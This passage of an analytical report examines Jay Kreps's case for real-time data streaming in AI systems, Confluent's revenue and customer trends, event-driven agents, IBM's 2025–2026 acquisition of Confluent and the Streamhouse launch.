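The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, scored 51.7 percent overall, and the smallest scored 29.9 percent. Even when the search had found the current fact, adding an outdated passage reduced performance by at least 20 percent. Models given only outdated information did worse than models given nothing relevant. They often gave a confident wrong answer, while models with no relevant information tended to say they did not know.

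This supports Kreps's claim that the quality of context matters, but it does not test streaming. Old and new passages mix when the old ones are not deleted, and a nightly job that rebuilds the whole index would remove them. A stream that only adds records would keep them, as the Real-Time Context Engine can under Kafka's default setting. The facts were also public and had changed over months, unlike orders that change by the hour.

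The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at choosing between two dated passages. A better model helps less when the only available record is old. It can warn the user that the record is old or check elsewhere, but it can't deduce from it that a refund went through at noon.

In May 2024 Kreps described a Confluent customer that analyses calls for contact centres and had cut its response time from over a minute to as little as 10 milliseconds. In October 2025 he described another customer, a chain of nearly 200 health clubs whose AI companion could use members' data within seconds instead of hours. He named neither company. Both stories are about speed, and neither compares the answers a model gave with fresh data against those it gave with old data.

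Anthropic's head of applied AI for enterprises, Rachel Lo, also supported the argument at Confluent's New Orleans conference, saying that businesses would struggle to build powerful agents without the right data architecture, however intelligent the model. This is plausible, but she was speaking about a Confluent product that feeds data to Anthropic's models, while Confluent's chief executive sat on Anthropic's board.

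### Cost and self-interest

Kreps was selling the technology he recommended, and he made much of his case on calls with investors. In October 2025 he told them that AI was in many ways an acceleration of what Confluent already did for customers. His financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and he was already recommending data streams in 2013, before Confluent existed. But someone who has recommended the same technology for twelve years is likely to see a need for it in each new problem, so a buyer should ask whether an hourly batch job would be enough.

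Streaming is expensive, as Kreps told investors in Confluent's *Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). He said Kafka needs full-time staff, and that large technology companies that had built their own platforms on it employed teams of 20 or more engineers to maintain them. He also cited a 2022 study that ranked Kafka as the fifth-highest-paying technical skill. He was arguing for Confluent's cloud service, which he said would cost less than running the free software.

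In 2025 a large customer whose business is AI moved from Confluent's cloud service to streaming software it managed itself. Confluent expected the move to reduce its cloud revenue by a low single-digit percentage in the last quarter of the year. The customer still used streaming, so its decision is stronger evidence about the appeal of Confluent's cloud service to a very large user than about the value of real-time data.

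## AI agents, the pace of enterprise adoption and the sale to IBM

### From trials to daily use

On 30 July 2025 Kreps told investors that much of companies' use of AI in 2024 had been early experimentation, according to MarketBeat's *Confluent Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He said only a few dozen uses had been in production (in daily use by the business). He expected that number to grow tenfold in 2025, across a few hundred customers.

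He seems to have meant Confluent's own customers. The company had about 6,500 of them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), so 300 with AI in production would be less than 5 percent. The forecast also counted every use equally, whether it was a chatbot for one small team or a system that serves every customer of a bank.

Kreps said a public body in New Zealand was deploying agents to handle regulatory work and answer citizens in minutes instead of hours. An astronomy institute was deploying them to sort telescope alerts before rare, short-lived events faded, and a Philippine power company was deploying them to pick out critical failures. These projects were unfinished, so they are better evidence of what customers wanted than of what agents had achieved. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was further along. It used Confluent to send every change in its app to the vector database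 that its AI searches. Kreps said this had tripled the productivity of Notion's platform team, but he gave no figure for the accuracy of the AI's answers.

The table sets these remarks beside his others on the subject.

| Date | Kreps's claim | Obstacle he named |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Companies were settling on retrieval-augmented generation | Made-up answers, and control over who sees which data |
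| September 2024 | A general chatbot could not take on an important job in a business | It lacks the company's own data |
| July 2025 | Production uses would grow tenfold that year | Agents need up-to-date data from across the business |
| October 2025 | Demonstrations often succeed where systems in daily use struggle | Data that someone prepared once by hand, and reliability below 99.99 percent |
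| December 2025 | Companies need their data in order to make use of AI | Data that does not move freely between systems |
| March 2026 | Companies were moving from experiments to running their business on AI | Data that does not flow continuously |

Nearly every obstacle Kreps described is about data, which was Confluent's business. He said much less about who is responsible for an agent's mistakes or how to persuade a department to change the way it works, although it had taken him nine months to persuade other teams at LinkedIn to adopt Kafka.

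### Agents that respond to events

A chatbot responds to a question, and the person who asked usually reads the answer before anything else happens. An event-driven agent starts work when a certain kind of record arrives, without anyone asking.

Suppose a power company's transformer reports its temperature every ten seconds. An ordinary program reads the stream and ignores normal readings. After three high readings in a row, it writes a new event, "transformer overheating", which starts the agent. The agent looks up the current load, the maintenance history and the weather, and the model proposes moving some of the load elsewhere and sending a crew. Other software checks which of these steps the agent may take alone and which need an engineer's approval. The agent then records what it did as another event, so staff and other agents can see it.

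The first program matters because language models are too expensive to run on every event. Kreps says Wix, which hosts websites, processes more than 30 billion events a day on Confluent's service. If each model call cost a hundredth of a cent, calling a model for every event would cost $3 million a day.

Agents of this kind give Kreps a better argument for streaming than chatbots do. A chatbot can query the original system when a user asks a question, but an agent that acts without a user's request needs something to start it, and a nightly batch can't do that during the day. Kafka is not always necessary, because a direct message is enough when one system has to alert one program. A log like Kafka's is more useful when several programs need the same event, or when engineers want to replay past events to test a new version of the agent.

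Agents that act without a request can also fail in new ways. Kafka can deliver an event twice after a crash, and an agent that doesn't check for duplicates would then send two crews. An agent can also trigger itself repeatedly. If it moves load to a second transformer and that one overheats, the new alert may prompt it to move the load back, and so on until someone stops it.

### What companies had deployed by late 2026

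In the October 2026 IDC survey, about 16 percent of organisations had real-time data in every workflow that needed it. Millward reported that 8 percent of surveyed organisations with limited real-time data integration were running multiple agentic applications in production, compared with more than 50 percent of those with comprehensive coverage.

Kreps's argument predicts this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that streaming made the agents possible. A company with a large engineering budget is likely to have both streaming and agents, and some companies may have installed streaming because they had already decided to build agents. The second figure may also be based on only about 100 of the 635 respondents, if "comprehensive" refers to the 16 percent.

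Both groups could buy the same models, so the difference between them comes from the companies' data, money, staff and willingness to take risks. A survey of deployment is therefore a poor guide to what models can do. Models improved greatly between Kreps's 2024 remarks and the survey, but a company that buys a better model still has to connect it to company records and decide what it may do unsupervised.

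If use of agents rises with real-time coverage, the two percentages also imply that roughly between 15 percent and half of all organisations in the sample run several agentic applications. Kreps was right about the direction, but his March 2026 remark about companies running their business on AI described the leaders better than it did the rest.

The respondents ranked trust as the main challenge in moving data in real time. More than 30 percent planned to raise spending on data governance and observability (tools for seeing what a system is doing) by at least a quarter. So besides speed, they needed to know that the data was right and that they could control its use.

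### The customer that moved away

The large AI customer that moved away from Confluent's cloud service in 2025 remained a Confluent customer. Rohan Sivaram, the chief financial officer, said on the July investor call that the customer was moving broadly towards managing its own data platforms. It had since signed a contract for Confluent Platform, the licensed software that customers run themselves, but would spend much less with Confluent overall from the fourth quarter. Kreps said that the customer was making the same change with several other suppliers and would keep using the cloud service for limited purposes. Finviz's *5 must read analyst questions from Confluent's Q2 earnings call* also reports his explanation. Neither executive named the customer.

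Confluent's cloud revenue rose from $117 million in the second quarter of 2024 to $150.5 million a year later. A percentage point of growth was therefore worth a little over $1 million a quarter, and the few points that Confluent expected to lose probably amounted to a few million dollars, compared with total quarterly revenue of $282 million. The brokers Stifel and TD Cowen still cut their ratings to "hold". Stifel's reasons included the customer's move, reduced cloud use and fewer new workloads, according to *Confluent downgraded on cloud growth slowdown, execution concerns* (2025).

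The customer was still willing to pay for Confluent's software, but no longer wanted Confluent to run most of it. Kreps had argued that the cloud service costs less than employing engineers to run Kafka. But the cloud bill grows with use, and for a big enough user it can exceed the engineers' salaries.

LinkedIn had gone further and replaced Kafka itself. When an analyst asked about this on the same call, Kreps called it "kind of a non-issue". He said LinkedIn had made the change long before discussing it publicly, and that its new system was too closely tied to its own infrastructure to compete with Confluent. That is a fair answer about competition, but LinkedIn's decision also shows that a very large user, even the company that created Kafka, can outgrow it. Few banks or retailers could build a replacement, and Kreps said Confluent won well over 90 percent of its attempts to displace the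 cloud providers' own streaming services.

AI had given customers a new reason to want streaming, but Confluent's growth was slowing, which was a bigger problem than the loss of one customer. Its cloud revenue had grown 40 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2024 (Confluent, 2024), but only 28 percent in the following year. Large customers were trimming their existing use and adding new uses slowly. Jason Ader, an analyst at William Blair, said that investors had expected growing use of AI to help, and that it felt as if the company was "back to square one". Kreps replied that the small, fast-growing parts of the business would eventually dominate, but first had to become large enough to offset the cuts. Sales of Confluent's paid version of Flink, the stream-processing system, had tripled in six months but were still only about $10 million a year, or 1 percent of expected subscription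 revenue.

### The sale

IBM announced on 8 December 2025 that it would buy Confluent for $31 a share in cash. That was 34 percent above the last closing price, and above the price targets that Stifel ($21) and TD Cowen ($24) had set in July.

The venture investor Tunguz (2025) calculated in *Streaming Comes into the Fold* that the offer valued Confluent at $11.1 billion, or 10.0 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. Cisco had paid 5.3 times revenue for the data company Splunk in 2023, and Salesforce 11.7 times for Tableau in 2019. Kreps had told investors in 2021 that the market for data in motion could become as large as the database market. Four years later, investors still valued the database company MongoDB more highly relative to revenue, at 14.4 times, although it was growing only slightly faster than Confluent, at 21 percent against 19.

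Tunguz thought Confluent kept its customers well but struggled to win new ones. In the third quarter of 2025 it gained a net 36 customers paying at least $20,000 a year, on a base of about 2,500. It was still losing money, with an operating margin of roughly −27 percent, though ten points better than a year earlier.

Kreps's letter to staff, which Confluent published on the day of the announcement, gave the price per share but did not mention the slower growth or the losses. He wrote that data is central to what companies need to use AI, and that IBM, like him, expected companies to run on continuous streams of events. He argued that IBM could take Confluent's technology to far more organisations, and that its earlier purchases of Red Hat and HashiCorp showed it understood open source. He had good reason to leave the company's results to the shareholders' documents, but the slowdown helps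 to explain why a company so confident in its future would sell, since a larger sales force could plausibly remedy its shortage of new customers.

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, gave a similar reason in the company's announcement (IBM, 2025). He said that companies' data is spread across public and private clouds, data centres and countless suppliers, and that with Confluent IBM would offer a "smart data platform" built for AI. IBM expected the purchase to add to its adjusted earnings within the first full year and to generate cash by the second.

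The sale closed on 17 March 2026, a few months earlier than planned. In the statement from Confluent (2026), Rob Thomas, who heads IBM's software business, said that transactions happen in milliseconds and "AI decisions need to happen just as fast". This overstates the need, because a language model often takes a second or more to write an answer, so an agent built on one will rarely do better with data that is a millisecond old than a second old. Thomas made a stronger case when he compared live data with data that is hours old.

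### Praise and warnings

In *Why IBM Paid $11B For Real-Time AI, Not Kafka* (2026), the research firm Forrester thought IBM might have bought Confluent cheaply. Forrester saw the value as control of the data that agents need when they act inside live systems. IBM already sold most of the other parts needed to run such agents. An event passing through Confluent could start an agent on watsonx, IBM's AI platform, and the agent could then use tools through the Model Context Protocol. IBM's existing software could apply the same access rules at every step. Forrester added that this depended on IBM carrying it out well.

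Forrester was less optimistic about what the sale meant for Confluent's customers. They would gain IBM's reach and mainframe connections, but Forrester expected the product plans to favour IBM's other products. It predicted that many customers would wait and see, and watch for tighter licences. IBM had promised Red Hat its own governance, brand and product plans, and Forrester said it had seen nothing similar for Confluent. Kreps had in fact told staff that Confluent would remain "a distinct brand and business within IBM", but a separate brand does not guarantee independent product plans.

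A harsher comment, posted anonymously on Hacker News, described IBM's purchases of Red Hat, HashiCorp and Confluent as a way to lock companies into support contracts. This criticism is weak for Kafka itself, because the software is free, other vendors support it, and the AI customer had just shown that a company can move most of its streaming off Confluent's cloud. Customers would find it harder to give up the paid products Confluent has built around Kafka.

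### Streamhouse

Confluent launched the largest of these under IBM's ownership on 4 November 2026, at its Current conference in San Francisco. IBM's *Confluent Introduces Its Streamhouse Architecture to Power AI With Real-Time Business Context* (2026) describes a Streamhouse as a data architecture that continuously captures, processes, governs and serves the current state of a business. The newest part of the Streamhouse is Lightning Tables, which turns Kafka topics into tables that programs can query. Millward reported Confluent's claim that new data appears in a table within about 100 milliseconds and that a query takes another 10 to 100 milliseconds. The Real-Time Context Engine, which supplies agents with current data, now provides access to these tables.

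IBM illustrates the idea with an airline that has cancelled a flight. One system tracks where each aircraft is, another when it will depart, and a third which seats are free. If the three update at different times, a rebooking agent may find a free seat on a connecting flight without knowing that the passenger's first flight will arrive too late for the connection. A Streamhouse would combine the updates so that the agent could check all three facts together. It would not hold the seat, so two agents could still see the same one free at the same moment, and the reservation system would have to decide which passenger gets it.

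IBM says a Streamhouse works alongside data warehouses and adds a layer for immediate decisions. This claim is more modest than Kreps's view in 2013 that a system built for streams could also do the work of batch systems.

The consulting firm Accenture, which IBM presents as a successful user, sends about 80 percent of its data through Kafka. Thomas Mahaffey, its chief data strategist, said that staffing requests now reach the right people within seconds instead of days, and that getting insights from data takes days instead of months. Streaming suits the staffing requests, but a nightly batch is fast enough for insights that take days, so part of Accenture's gain probably came from replacing a tangle of old connections with one shared system.

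The launch gives mixed evidence on Forrester's warning. On the day the sale closed, Confluent had connected its products to IBM's mainframes, its messaging software and watsonx. But it released Lightning Tables first on Amazon's cloud, and its service for running language models works with those hosted by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. IBM has reported that Confluent helped its data business grow 20 percent over the year. Some of that growth may simply come from adding Confluent's revenue, which the business did not have a year earlier.

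### Who runs Confluent

In the closing statement Kreps said he was excited to see "what we'll build together", and First Round Review still introduced him as chief executive nine days later. The evidence from May is weaker. An organisation chart of Anthropic by Palazzolo of The Information, last updated on 18 May, listed him as CEO of Confluent, but it also listed Jason Matheny as a member of Anthropic's trust, which Matheny had left in 2023. Confluent's video listing from the next day is stronger evidence, though it could also be out of date.

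The *Unofficial Current SF 26 agenda* (2026) lists Shaun Clowes, now IBM's general manager of Confluent and data, first among the speakers for the November conference's main keynote. The others are colleagues from Confluent and guests from Accenture, Indeed and Together AI. Kreps, who gave the keynote in earlier years, is not listed. He most likely handed over the running of the company between late March and early November. It is unclear exactly when, or whether he still works for IBM.
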